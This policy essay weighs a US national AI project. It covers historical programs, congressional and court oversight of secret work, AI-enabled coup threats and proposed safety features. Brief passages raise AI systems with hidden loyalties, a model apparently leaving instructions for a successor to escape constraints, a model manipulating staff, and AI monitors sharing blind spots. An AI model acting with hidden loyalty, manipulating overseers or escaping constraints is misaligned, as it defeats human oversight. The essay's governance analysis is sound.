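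*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the project's total budget at ¥54.15 billion ($416.54 million) and its core staff at about 100 young engineers, most of them on loan from Japanese companies. The main project ran from fiscal 1982 through fiscal 1992, followed by a two-year extension, according to the *FGCS Digital Archive*.

The FGCS engineers did build fast parallel machines and an operating system for them. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised them for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software. He put the economic impact so far at "probably close to zero", but thought this was the wrong test for basic research. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, also argue that the project was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive.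 That is a fair defense of its commercial record, but the project also failed to produce a machine that could converse or reason broadly, as originally envisioned.

The Fifth Generation project adapted badly when its field changed. In 1982, researchers around the world expected AI to need dedicated machines. By the end of the decade, ordinary computers with mass-produced chips had become so fast and cheap that few people wanted dedicated ones. Haridi and Sundström complained in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* that most of the project's software ran only on its own hardware, so outside researchers could hardly use it or point out its faults.

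*R&D History of the FGCS Project* describes a flexible plan with three stages, each planned in detail only at the end of the one before, and a budget that depended on results. But Haridi and Sundström found that the last four years went mostly into prototypes of technology the researchers had envisioned in the middle stage. They blamed the fixed end date, because researchers who have promised a machine by a certain date have to stop exploring and start building it. *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* similarly concludes that managers ran basic research under a framework better suited to industrial development. The reviews between stages evidently allowed changes to the plan's details but not to its basic direction.

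ICOT, the institute that had run the project, began trying in April 1993 to make its technology work with existing computers. This was the right correction, but it came after the main project had ended.

One can also see Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project as a brave experiment. *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project* credits Japan with being the only country willing to take the risk. A country can tolerate the failure of such an experiment when the experiment is one of many, and in the 1980s companies and universities elsewhere were free to try other approaches.

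### DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative

The American program was partly a response to the Japanese one. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, spent an extra $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). DARPA commissioned this history but later withdrew its support, and Roland and Shiman never got full access to the agency's records.

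DARPA planned to advance chips, parallel computers and AI software together until they produced machine intelligence. Three military applications would show that the plan worked: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help commanders manage a battle. DARPA funded and coordinated the work but left the research to others. By 1987 it was supporting 153 projects at 91 institutions.

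The program's weak point was coordination. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted long. The two men who had launched the program disagreed about whether researchers should follow the most promising technology or work toward the promised applications. Both left in 1985, along with the manager who was supposed to reconcile their plans. *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, calls the view from inside DARPA "unsettling" because the agency was widely regarded as one of the best research agencies in the government.

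Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought AI was possible but nowhere near ready. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon. Within two years he had cut the budget for AI and robotics from $47 million to less than $31 million and ended the office's funding for the self-driving vehicle. He favored parallel computers, which were making rapid progress. The program gradually shifted to building faster machines, and it quietly ended in 1993.

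The program produced some useful results. One system cut a task for Pacific Fleet staff from 15 hours to 90 minutes. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) describes the program's self-driving vehicle as the next major advance in its field. But the program never combined these parts into an intelligent machine.

DARPA changed course more readily than Japan did because it mostly held contracts that it could cut or leave to expire. But this also made its support less reliable. A new director could drop whatever his predecessor had favored, and researchers who needed ten years of steady support might get three. That would be a serious problem for alignment research, which may show few results for a long time.

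Neither government chose neural networks, which learn from examples and are the basis of today's frontier models, as its main approach, although Schwartz began funding some work on them. Private investors also chose poorly, putting money into companies that built special computers for AI. Symbolics, the best known of these, went bankrupt in 1993. The two programs are therefore weak evidence that governments are worse than companies at choosing technologies.

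The history of neural network research is evidence for keeping several independent funders. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers who kept the field going, left Carnegie Mellon University for Toronto in 1987, partly because he didn't want to depend on American military money. Canadian public funds later supported his work. A national project that banned only the largest training runs would still leave people like Hinton free to study small models. But if an idea worked only at the frontier, its inventor would have to convince the project's director, and would have nobody else to ask if the director refused.

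### Keeping up with AI

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, was doubling about every four months. At that rate, models that can complete one-hour tasks today would be followed a year later by models that can complete eight-hour tasks.

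Federal agencies start preparing a budget about 18 months before they can spend the money. At one doubling every four months, the length of tasks AI systems can do would grow by a factor of about 23 in that time, so officials who planned for systems that do one-hour tasks would have to manage systems that do tasks of about three working days. Even over Warp Speed's seven months, task length would more than triple. Nobody knows how long the trend will last, and extending it over the 12 years of an average weapon program gives absurd numbers.

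The comparison is somewhat unfair to the government. A national project would start with working labs, and Congress could give it flexible money and exempt it from purchasing rules. A doubling in task length also does not mean that the best research method changes every four months. The difficulty is with ordinary decisions, such as hiring a researcher, buying chips or replacing a test that models have learned to pass. If each took six months, the project would fall behind even under an excellent director.

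Regulators would also struggle to keep rules up to date if the rules described today's models in detail. But a slow regulator delays rule updates, while slow managers of a national project would also delay its safety work. And rules can avoid technical details, for example by giving evaluators a right of access.

### What a forced takeover could break

Much of what makes a lab work is tacit knowledge, which is what people know how to do but haven't written down, such as telling which warning signs in a training run are harmless. The government could take over the lab's buildings, chips and weights and still lose that knowledge.

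The nuclear weapons program lost some knowledge of this kind. In the 2000s the United States needed to make more Fogbank, the code name for a classified material used in an old warhead. The original plant had closed, few records remained, and nearly all the experts had left. Engineers spent years getting the process to work. They discovered that the old material had depended on an impurity that their cleaner modern process removed. The original workers had apparently never known that the impurity mattered.

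jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, argues that frontier labs are especially easy to damage in this way. The author, a blogger who spent a few years on the technical side of one, says that a handful of researchers can make the difference between leading and falling behind. Many of them are already rich, and no law can make them work hard. In the essay's imagined takeover, people first stop working late and begin writing memos to protect themselves. Three or four important researchers then leave within a month, and the reorganizations that follow slow down everyone else. The government ends up in control of a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

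The scenario is invented, and a former employee may overestimate how special such places are. But a real event supports part of it. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Those employees could move to another company, but in a country with only one legal frontier project, a researcher who quit would have to go abroad, do other work or retire. More people would therefore stay, though they might not work well. A merger that the labs helped design would also cause less resentment than a seizure.

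Security clearances would divide the teams that remained. In the Strategic Computing Initiative, researchers at Carnegie Mellon built a planning system for the Navy but weren't allowed to see the classified information it was meant to use. Roland and Shiman describe how the researchers had to guess what that information looked like and work with false data. Each time the Navy sent the system back to them, it first removed the real data. An uncleared safety researcher in a national project might likewise have to look for dangerous behavior without seeing the military tasks that triggered it.

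jhallard expects senior alignment researchers to be the first to leave after a government takeover, because they have strong convictions and would object most to removing a model's refusals. Their departure could weaken a lab's safety work before the takeover slowed anything else. The disruption could also erase much of the American lead over China.

A government takeover may disrupt a lab less as AI does more of the research. jhallard points out that a lab run by 15 executives and a mostly automated research process would look much more like a normal defense contractor, and governments know how to put pressure on executives. But if a government waited until then, fewer employees would be in a position to refuse a reckless order.

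### When slowness makes AI safer

People who fear AI could welcome a slow government project. If the US government took 12 years to build a dangerous model, everyone else would have more time to prepare. The extra time would help only if foreign developers were also slow, or too far behind to catch up during the delay.

The effect of a delay also depends on which work slows down. Suppose a project needs 12 months to train a dangerous model and 18 months to develop reliable ways of controlling it, so the model arrives six months before the controls. If bureaucracy makes everything take 50% longer, the model takes 18 months and the controls take 27, and the gap grows to nine months. Delaying only the training run by six months would close the gap. Slowing everything gives outsiders more time, but it can leave the project's safety work further behind.

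Governments have sometimes delayed the step in a program that would put people at risk. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three Apollo astronauts. NASA sent no crew into space for 21 months while engineers redesigned the capsule, and it still reached the moon by its deadline. In October 2020 the Food and Drug Administration, which was separate from the Warp Speed vaccine program, asked vaccine makers for about two months of safety data after the final dose. President Trump complained that this would make it harder to approve a vaccine before the election, but the agency kept the requirement. Factories continued making doses during the wait, so it delayed vaccinations much less than it otherwise would have.

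Slow work does the most harm when the deadline is fixed. Officials would not move HealthCare.gov's launch date, so late decisions at the beginning left almost no time for testing at the end. GAO found a similar pattern in eight weapon programs, which had postponed testing or other important steps during the past year without pushing back their delivery dates by a similar amount. In a national AI project with a promised date, the final safety tests would be the easiest part of the schedule to shorten.

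## Democratic oversight of a classified AI program

Supporters of a national project argue that it would at least answer to voters. Americans elect the president who would command it and the Congress that would fund it, whereas they cannot vote out the head of a company. Judges could also rule on whether the project had broken the law. If elected officials could find and correct its mistakes, the project might be safer in the long run than a company that made fewer.

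To hold the project accountable, people outside it would need the power to learn what it was doing, judge whether this was lawful and wise, and stop it. The government would almost certainly classify the project, because protecting the model's weights is one of the main reasons to create it.

| Power | Regulated private company | Classified state project |
|---|---|---|
| To learn | Subpoenas, lawsuits, stock market filings, former employees | Briefings for cleared legislators, largely on the executive's terms |
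| To judge | Any expert can study what comes out | A few cleared staff, who can't consult most outside experts |
| To stop | A court order, a new law, or a regulator with shutdown powers | The president's order, a funding cut, or a new law |

A state project compares most favorably with private labs in how easily it can be stopped, since a president could halt it with one order. But a pending bill would give the government a similar power over private labs. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful commercial systems to be slowed or shut down, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Classification most weakens the ability to learn about a program, and nobody can judge or stop a program without knowing it exists.

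### Congress and secret programs

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946, was the strongest committee Congress has ever had for overseeing a secret program. It had nine members from each chamber, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Unlike other joint committees, it could also send bills to both chambers.

The committee mostly used this power to push for more weapons and reactors. Its chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, pressed President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, and members later wanted the commission to build reactors faster. Some members represented states that depended on the program, including Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, home of Los Alamos, and Henry Jackson of Washington, home of Hanford. The committee did hold public hearings on radioactive fallout in 1957, where scientists disagreed about the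 danger. But by the 1970s, critics in Congress thought it promoted the industry it was supposed to oversee, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

The committee had more access than any AI committee is likely to get, so it failed mainly through poor judgment. Almost all the legislators who knew enough to criticize the program sat on the committee, and they had built their careers on the program.

Before the 1970s, a few senior legislators oversaw the CIA informally and often preferred not to know much. In December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that the agency had spied on Americans at home. A Senate committee under Frank Church then investigated for more than a year. It found that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders and opened Americans' mail, and that the FBI had tried to discredit Martin Luther King Jr. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and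 the House followed in 1977.

These committees can see classified information, but presidents have sometimes decided when to share it with them. In January 1986 President Reagan authorized secret arms sales to Iran and told the CIA not to inform the committees. A Lebanese magazine exposed the sales that November. Reagan's staff had also used some of the profits to support the Contras, rebels in Nicaragua, although Congress had cut off military aid to them in 1984.

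Congress's strongest means of stopping a program is its control over funding, but an administration can get around it, as the Contra affair shows. An administration can also get around it through secrecy. In 2003 Congress ended funding for Total Information Awareness, a DARPA program to search huge collections of personal data for terrorists, but parts of it reportedly continued under classified budgets. An AI project that sold its models would have its own income, so cutting its funding would stop it only if the law required the project to hand that income to the Treasury.

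Legislators who learn about a secret program may be unable to challenge it publicly. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper replied. Wyden knew this was false, because the intelligence committee had heard about the NSA's collection of phone records, but he couldn't say so. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, but only after Edward Snowden had made the program public by illegally leaking documents in June 2013.

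The committees have had successes. Beginning in 2009, Senate committee staff read more than six million pages of CIA records on the agency's brutal interrogation of terrorism suspects. During the inquiry, CIA employees improperly searched the computers the staff were using. The committee published a long and damning summary in December 2014, almost six years after President Obama ended the program. A determined committee can reconstruct what a secret agency did, but an inquiry into an AI project would need to finish before the project trained several more generations of models.

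### The radiation experiments

Secrecy can also keep a program's victims from learning that they have grounds for complaint. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its successor injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to find out how much of it the body retains, so that they could set safe limits for workers in the bomb plants. Only one patient's medical file contains any record of consent.

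In April 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission ordered staff to keep secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The Joint Committee already had a right to full information by then. Congress did not look closely until 1986, when a subcommittee under Representative Ed Markey published a report on 31 experiments involving about 700 people, but the report attracted little attention. In November 1993 the journalist Eileen Welsome named several of the patients injected with plutonium in the *Albuquerque Tribune*, and two months later President Clinton appointed an advisory committee to investigate.

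In October 1995, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments reported that the federal government had sponsored nearly 4,000 such experiments between 1944 and 1974. Most used doses so small that they were unlikely to hurt anyone. But the committee also found that officials had kept some experiments secret to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits, even though national security didn't require it.

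Even the government's safety rules could be secret. In 1953 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson required researchers studying atomic, biological and chemical warfare to get written consent from their human subjects. The order was Top Secret, so many of the people who needed to follow it probably never saw it.

This history shows how long a classified program can conceal harm. Most of the plutonium patients had died before anyone outside the government could identify them. But it isn't evidence that governments treat people worse than companies do, since medical ethics were looser everywhere in the 1940s, and universities and private hospitals took part in many of these experiments.

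### What courts can see

Courts can't consider evidence that the government withholds under the state secrets privilege, which covers evidence that could endanger national security. The Supreme Court established the privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). An Air Force bomber testing secret equipment had crashed in Georgia in October 1948, and the widows of three civilian engineers aboard sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and the Court accepted that refusal without reading the report. A daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report in 2000. It described serious maintenance failures but, in the families' view, no military secrets.

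Secrecy can also stop a lawsuit at the outset. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government was listening to them. People who suspected that a secret AI project was monitoring them would have the same problem.

A company can't invoke the state secrets privilege, although the government can invoke it on the company's behalf. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI could normally demand internal emails about what its engineers knew. If the same engineers did the same work in a classified project, the government could refuse to produce the emails.

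### A black box inside another

AI would make these old difficulties worse, as the law professor Ashley Deeks explains in *The Double Black Box* (2025), a book on AI in national security. Deeks starts from the paradox that national security decisions are among the most important a government makes but generally the ones it explains least. In a podcast about the book, also titled *The Double Black Box*, Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja (2025) describe this secrecy as the outer box. The inner box is the AI system, whose workings even its operators may not understand.

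Normally an overseer who gets past the secrecy can read a memo and ask the official who wrote it to explain the decision. If an AI system made or shaped the decision, there may be no memo and no official who can explain it. In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of the book, Patel (2025) describes how this affects each group of overseers. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a system, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not know why an AI-powered weapon failed, how much freedom it had to act, or whether a system helped to write an intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate.

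In October 2026, two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House for a closed-door briefing on Trump's own use of chatbots, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. They relied on press reports that Trump had spent hours asking Musk's chatbot Grok for advice, including on how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president. They also cited a US strike that killed 123 children at an Iranian elementary school as an example of AI misuse, but they could write only that if a chatbot's faulty advice had caused the deaths, Americans had a right to know.

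Deeks wants Congress to pass a law that would restrict high-risk uses of AI in national security, keep AI out of nuclear command, and require reports like those on covert operations. Patel supports reporting but doubts that covert-operation reporting would suit AI. A covert operation is a single event that officials can report, while an AI system that helps run a battlefield may operate continuously and make many small recommendations. Congress would first have to define which decisions must be reported, then find staff who could understand the reports. Patel also points out that the government has published redacted rulings from its secret surveillance court, so it could probably reveal more about its AI than it claims it can.

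Nobody fully understands the models in private labs either, but a merger would also put all frontier development behind government secrecy. With several private developers, some of the work would still be secret, and the secret part is growing. In June 2026, Trump ordered officials to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models, according to Hendrix (2026), in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. But outside researchers can examine the models the companies sell.

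Patel thought technology companies were unlikely to restrain national security agencies, because the companies were eager to sell to them. Anthropic was an exception seven months later, when it refused the Pentagon's terms.

### Concentrated power

Weak oversight would be less alarming if the project built something of limited use. Critics fear that its leaders could use advanced AI to escape oversight altogether. Their argument runs roughly like this:

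1. A ruler who wants to break the law needs many people's help, including soldiers, officials and technicians.
2. Some of those people refuse, and others tell the press or the courts.
3. Advanced AI could do much of their work, and would do it for whoever controlled the system.
4. A single project would put the most capable AI under one chain of command, with no domestic rival that could expose its misuse or match its abilities.
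5. So a few people could seize power, or refuse to give it up, with much less resistance than they would meet today.

History supports the first two premises. In March 2004 senior Justice Department officials and the director of the FBI prepared to resign because they thought part of a secret surveillance program was illegal, and President Bush changed the program. Congress played little part in the change, and the public didn't learn of the program for another 21 months. In December 2024 the president of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, but many soldiers acted slowly and reluctantly. Lawmakers got inside and voted 190 to 0 to lift the decree. The Constitutional Court later attributed this to resistance by citizens and the passive conduct of soldiers and police.

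An illegal operation is easier to keep secret when fewer people are involved. If it needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is about 0.004%. If AI reduces the number to 20, that chance rises to 82%. Real people influence each other, and the 20 would probably be unusually loyal, which makes exposure even less likely.

The third premise depends on abilities that AI doesn't fully have yet. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought examine it in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), where they describe three dangers:

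- Open loyalty to a leader. A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him and not the law.
- Secret loyalty. Someone trains a system to serve him while it appears to serve everyone, and the armed forces or other agencies then adopt it.
- Exclusive access. A few people inside a project use its best systems for hacking, weapons design or political strategy before anyone else has anything comparable.

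These dangers could come from a company's leaders as well as a government's. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, checking them for hidden loyalties, and making sure no single person can direct the most capable ones. A system that reliably refused illegal orders would even be better than a soldier who might obey them out of fear. However, someone has to decide what the system will refuse, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about that decision.

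The fourth premise somewhat overstates how well rivals can expose each other. Google's researchers can't see what OpenAI does with an unreleased model. Rivals help more by giving employees somewhere else to work and by preventing any one group from having abilities nobody else can match. Jacob Coxon quit in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and accused both of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. A researcher who left a classified project could make the same general accusation but might go to prison for giving details.

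Aschenbrenner answers this objection in his essay on the project by arguing that courts, elections, laws and the separation of powers have restrained the American government for more than two centuries, while the special arrangements for governing AI labs collapsed the first time they were tested. He is referring to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman. He also notes that the US military could already overpower the civilian population, and that nobody tries to prevent it from doing so by giving companies their own nuclear weapons.

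He is right about company boards, but a regulated company would also answer to courts and inspectors, so the government's old institutions would still be at work. He lists generals who refuse illegal orders among the restraints on the government, but AI might make such generals unnecessary. The nuclear comparison has the same flaw. Nuclear bombs are of little use for governing a country, whereas advanced AI could read everyone's messages and run the tax office. The two centuries of experience come from institutions that depend on many people's cooperation, so they are much weaker evidence about a government that no longer needs it.

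### Seven safety features

Congress might be able to design a state project that avoids these dangers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) is the most detailed attempt at such a design, and it draws on interviews with experts on AI safety and governance. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a merger would be a good idea and asks only how to make one less dangerous. She aims to prevent accidents and misuse, and leaves the concentration of power out of scope. The table lists her seven features, but its last column is not from her paper.

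| Feature | What it would do | How a determined president could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Get warnings and dissent to the top quickly | Read the warnings and ignore them |
| Pause protocols | Let staff stop a training run, and require proof of safety before the next stage | Replace the people who ask for proof |
| Board oversight | Require experts' approval for large training runs | Fire members or leave seats empty |
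| Audit and risk monitoring | Check the safety work and estimate the risk separately | Fire the auditor and classify the estimates |
| Geopolitics division | Track rivals and plan for crises, including power grabs inside the project | Disregard its plans |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check a treaty at a national laboratory | Cut its budget |
| Automated research plan | Limit what AI systems may do in AI research | Appoint a board that relaxes the limits |

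The pause rules are the most original part of the proposal. Any technical employee who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could have a training run stopped, much as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to halt production. One designated person would carry out the order, and would have no contact with the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee would have to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams within about an hour. A credible threat would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that a saboteur could abuse this right, but thinks requiring senior approval for longer pauses limits the damage.

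Planned pauses would matter more. The project would have to stop before pretraining, after pretraining, before using a model internally, and each time it wanted to give the model access to more systems or data. Each time, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe enough, and more than a simple majority of the board would have to agree. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas NASA's managers put it on the people who wanted to delay the Challenger launch. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. She also thinks a merger would make it easier for the project to keep to its limits, because no American rival could overtake it.

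Hastings-Woodhouse borrows a process for handling dissent from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An employee there who disagrees with a technical decision can have a three-person panel review it, preferably including experts from outside the employee's chain of command. In the AI project, someone else could present the case to keep the employee anonymous, and the employee could appeal the result. She insists that the panel resolve the disagreement, not just record it.

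Manhattan Project scientists had no such procedure. In July 1945, about 70 of them signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard that asked President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first publishing surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition for days, and Truman apparently never saw it.

A dissent channel is useful against a manager who doesn't want to hear bad news, but a president could silence the dissenter by revoking their security clearance. Nobody can work on a classified project without one, and in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court left decisions about clearances almost entirely to the executive. Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954. He had opposed a crash program for the hydrogen bomb, and William Borden, a former head of staff for Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic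 Energy, had written to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent.

The main safeguard in Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal would be a board of civilians who understand catastrophic AI risks. Congress would give it legal authority to approve or forbid training runs at each new scale. She models appointments on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, with no more than three from one party. Her board would have more power than the nuclear board, which can only make recommendations to the Department of Energy. She limits it to questions of technical safety so that it wouldn't become another small group with control over how the country used AI.

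Recent events suggest that such a board would have trouble restraining a president who wanted to go faster. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. That September, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. He also fired three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Deeks treats as a possible model for overseeing AI, leaving it with too few members to make decisions. In June 2025 he fired a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Hastings-Woodhouse uses as a model. The Supreme Court let him keep fired members of two other boards out of office while they sued.

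A safeguard is less likely to survive the more it relies on people the president can dismiss. Congress could strengthen the board by making the project's funding depend on the board's approval, so that an empty board would block new training runs instead of allowing them. Federal employees who knowingly spend money that Congress has not provided can go to prison. Congress could also require the project to send every risk estimate automatically to named members of Congress from both parties. The president could still break these laws, as Reagan's staff evaded the limits on aid to the Contras, but he would need help from accountants, engineers and security officers who knew they were committing crimes.

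That protection would weaken as AI took over the project's work. An employee can't stop a dangerous training run if only AI systems are monitoring it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to set limits on automated research in advance. She designed this feature to prevent accidents, but it may be the most important of her seven for preventing abuse of power. Congress could also require a minimum number of people to approve each important step, and make sure that they don't all answer to the same superior.

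### A committee for AI

Congress may create a new body to oversee AI whether or not AI developers are merged into one project. In November 2026, the Center for American Progress called for a committee of members from both chambers in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. The think tank considers the danger from AI systems that automate AI research urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. Deeks had proposed a joint committee on AI a year earlier.

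Several Democratic senators want something similar. Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, reports that Senators Ruben Gallego and Ben Ray Luján separately asked for a Senate committee in September. Luján argued that AI falls under too many existing committees, from energy to financial markets, and that task forces can't provide sustained oversight. John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee again in November and Chris Van Hollen said he wanted a joint one, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. The Republican Ted Cruz said that taking AI away from the existing committees "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, who has more experience than most with how committees handle secrets, wanted to see the details first.

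The proposal's prospects are uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel to protect their own powers. On December 1 Senate Democrats chose Chuck Schumer over Van Hollen as their leader, and Schumer has not said whether he supports a joint committee.

A joint committee would have the best chance of learning about a classified project, because a few members and staff could develop expertise and hold clearances for years. But the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had those advantages and became a promoter of the program it oversaw. Congress could reduce this danger by limiting how long members serve, excluding legislators whose states depend on the industry, and letting other committees see the same information. The minority party would also need some power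 to investigate alone. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee kept Democrats out of interviews with Nvidia's executives about chips that had reached China, and that the Democrat Jim Himes could only protest.

Any committee would need help judging what it learned. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, wants to rebuild the Office of Technology Assessment, a group of technical advisers that Congress closed in 1995. The office had shown it could handle secret programs. In 1988 it warned that the software for President Reagan's planned missile defense might fail catastrophically the first time anyone needed it, though the Pentagon kept parts of the study secret. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*,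 prefers a commission with members from both parties and the private sector, like the one that investigated the September 11 attacks. A commission might agree on a plan faster than Congress could, but it would dissolve after reporting, and an AI project would need oversight for as long as it ran.

Neither a committee nor a commission could halt a training run by itself. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can overrule the executive only by passing a law, which the president may veto. A committee's most useful power would be the subpoena, which works better on companies because only a president can resist one by claiming executive privilege. In August 2026 House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*,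 notes that they also wanted AI executives to testify under oath, but only the Republican speaker could make that happen. From January 3, 2027, Democrats will be able to issue the subpoenas themselves. If the developers had already merged into a classified project, the president could tell the same executives not to answer.

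## Independent checks and shared mistakes

Legislators overseeing a classified AI project would depend on experts to tell them whether its models were safe, and experts can be wrong. Asking several experts helps most when their checks are independent, meaning the experts don't answer to the developer or share its methods. It helps much less when their errors are correlated, meaning they tend to make the same mistake for the same reason.

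A merger would help safety by leaving fewer organizations able to release a dangerous model, but it would probably also leave fewer able to discover that a model is dangerous. Simple arithmetic can show roughly how large each effect could be.

### Who can release a model and who can check it

Suppose several developers could each release the same dangerous model, and all of them want only what is best for the world. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse* that if each follows its own judgment, a release will happen more often than it should, because a single developer's mistake is enough. If each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the model safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, compared with 10% for one developer.

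Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, relates this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has often paid too much because everyone else valued the item less. Similarly, a developer that releases a model the others are holding back probably underestimated the danger most.

A merger would reduce this problem without removing it. If three foreign developers could also release the model, merging five American ones would lower the chance of a release from 57% to 34%. This assumes the merged project would judge as well as each company did. If pressure to beat China raised its chance of a wrong decision from 10% to 41%, it would be as dangerous as the five companies together. The curse matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall them. A company that only sells access to a model can withdraw it, though perhaps too late.

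Developers can also escape the curse by taking each other's judgment into account, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If three of the five developers had to agree before any of them could release the model, the chance of a release would fall below 1%, much lower than with a single developer. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, points to their concession that history does not clearly support the principle. Acting alone is valuable when the act is a warning. If each of five people has a 10% chance of noticing a hidden danger and making it public, the public has a 41% chance of hearing about it.

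Adding checkers makes a missed flaw less likely, but it helps less if the checkers share blind spots. If each checker has a 40% chance of missing a flaw, four independent checkers have a 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, chance of all missing it. If there is a 50% chance that the four share a blind spot and so succeed or fail together, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.026, or about 21%, which is about half the chance for a single checker.

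The number of organizations that can release a model and the number that check it can change separately. A law could require several outside checkers to approve each release, whether the developer is one of five companies or a single national project. The table combines the two calculations. It assumes that a developer releases a dangerous model only if it wrongly judges the model safe and every checker then misses the flaw. It also assumes that checkers' mistakes about one developer are independent of their mistakes about another.

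| Outside checks | One developer | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 41% |
| One checker | 4% | 18% |
| Four checkers who may share a blind spot | 2.1% | 10% |
| Four independent checkers | 0.3% | 1.3% |

If the checks stay the same, one developer is always safer than five, which favors a merger. But one project with a single checker is about three times as likely to release the dangerous AI system as five companies with four independent checkers each. Whether a merger helps in this model therefore depends on how many checks remain afterward.

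Adding checkers also means wrongly rejecting more safe models. If each of four independent checkers could veto a release, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe model, they would block about a third of safe models. A director in a hurry would soon want fewer checkers. Having a single objection trigger a closer look instead of a permanent ban would keep most of the benefit of independent checks.

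### AI models that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use AI models to test other models, because people can't read millions of pages of output. If models from different companies made different mistakes, they could check each other fairly well.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two unrelated models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them by chance. If they actually do so on 91%, an older measure gives them a similarity of

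(0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5

where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is complete overlap. Goel and colleagues improved this measure by also counting whether two models choose the same wrong answer and how confident they are in it.

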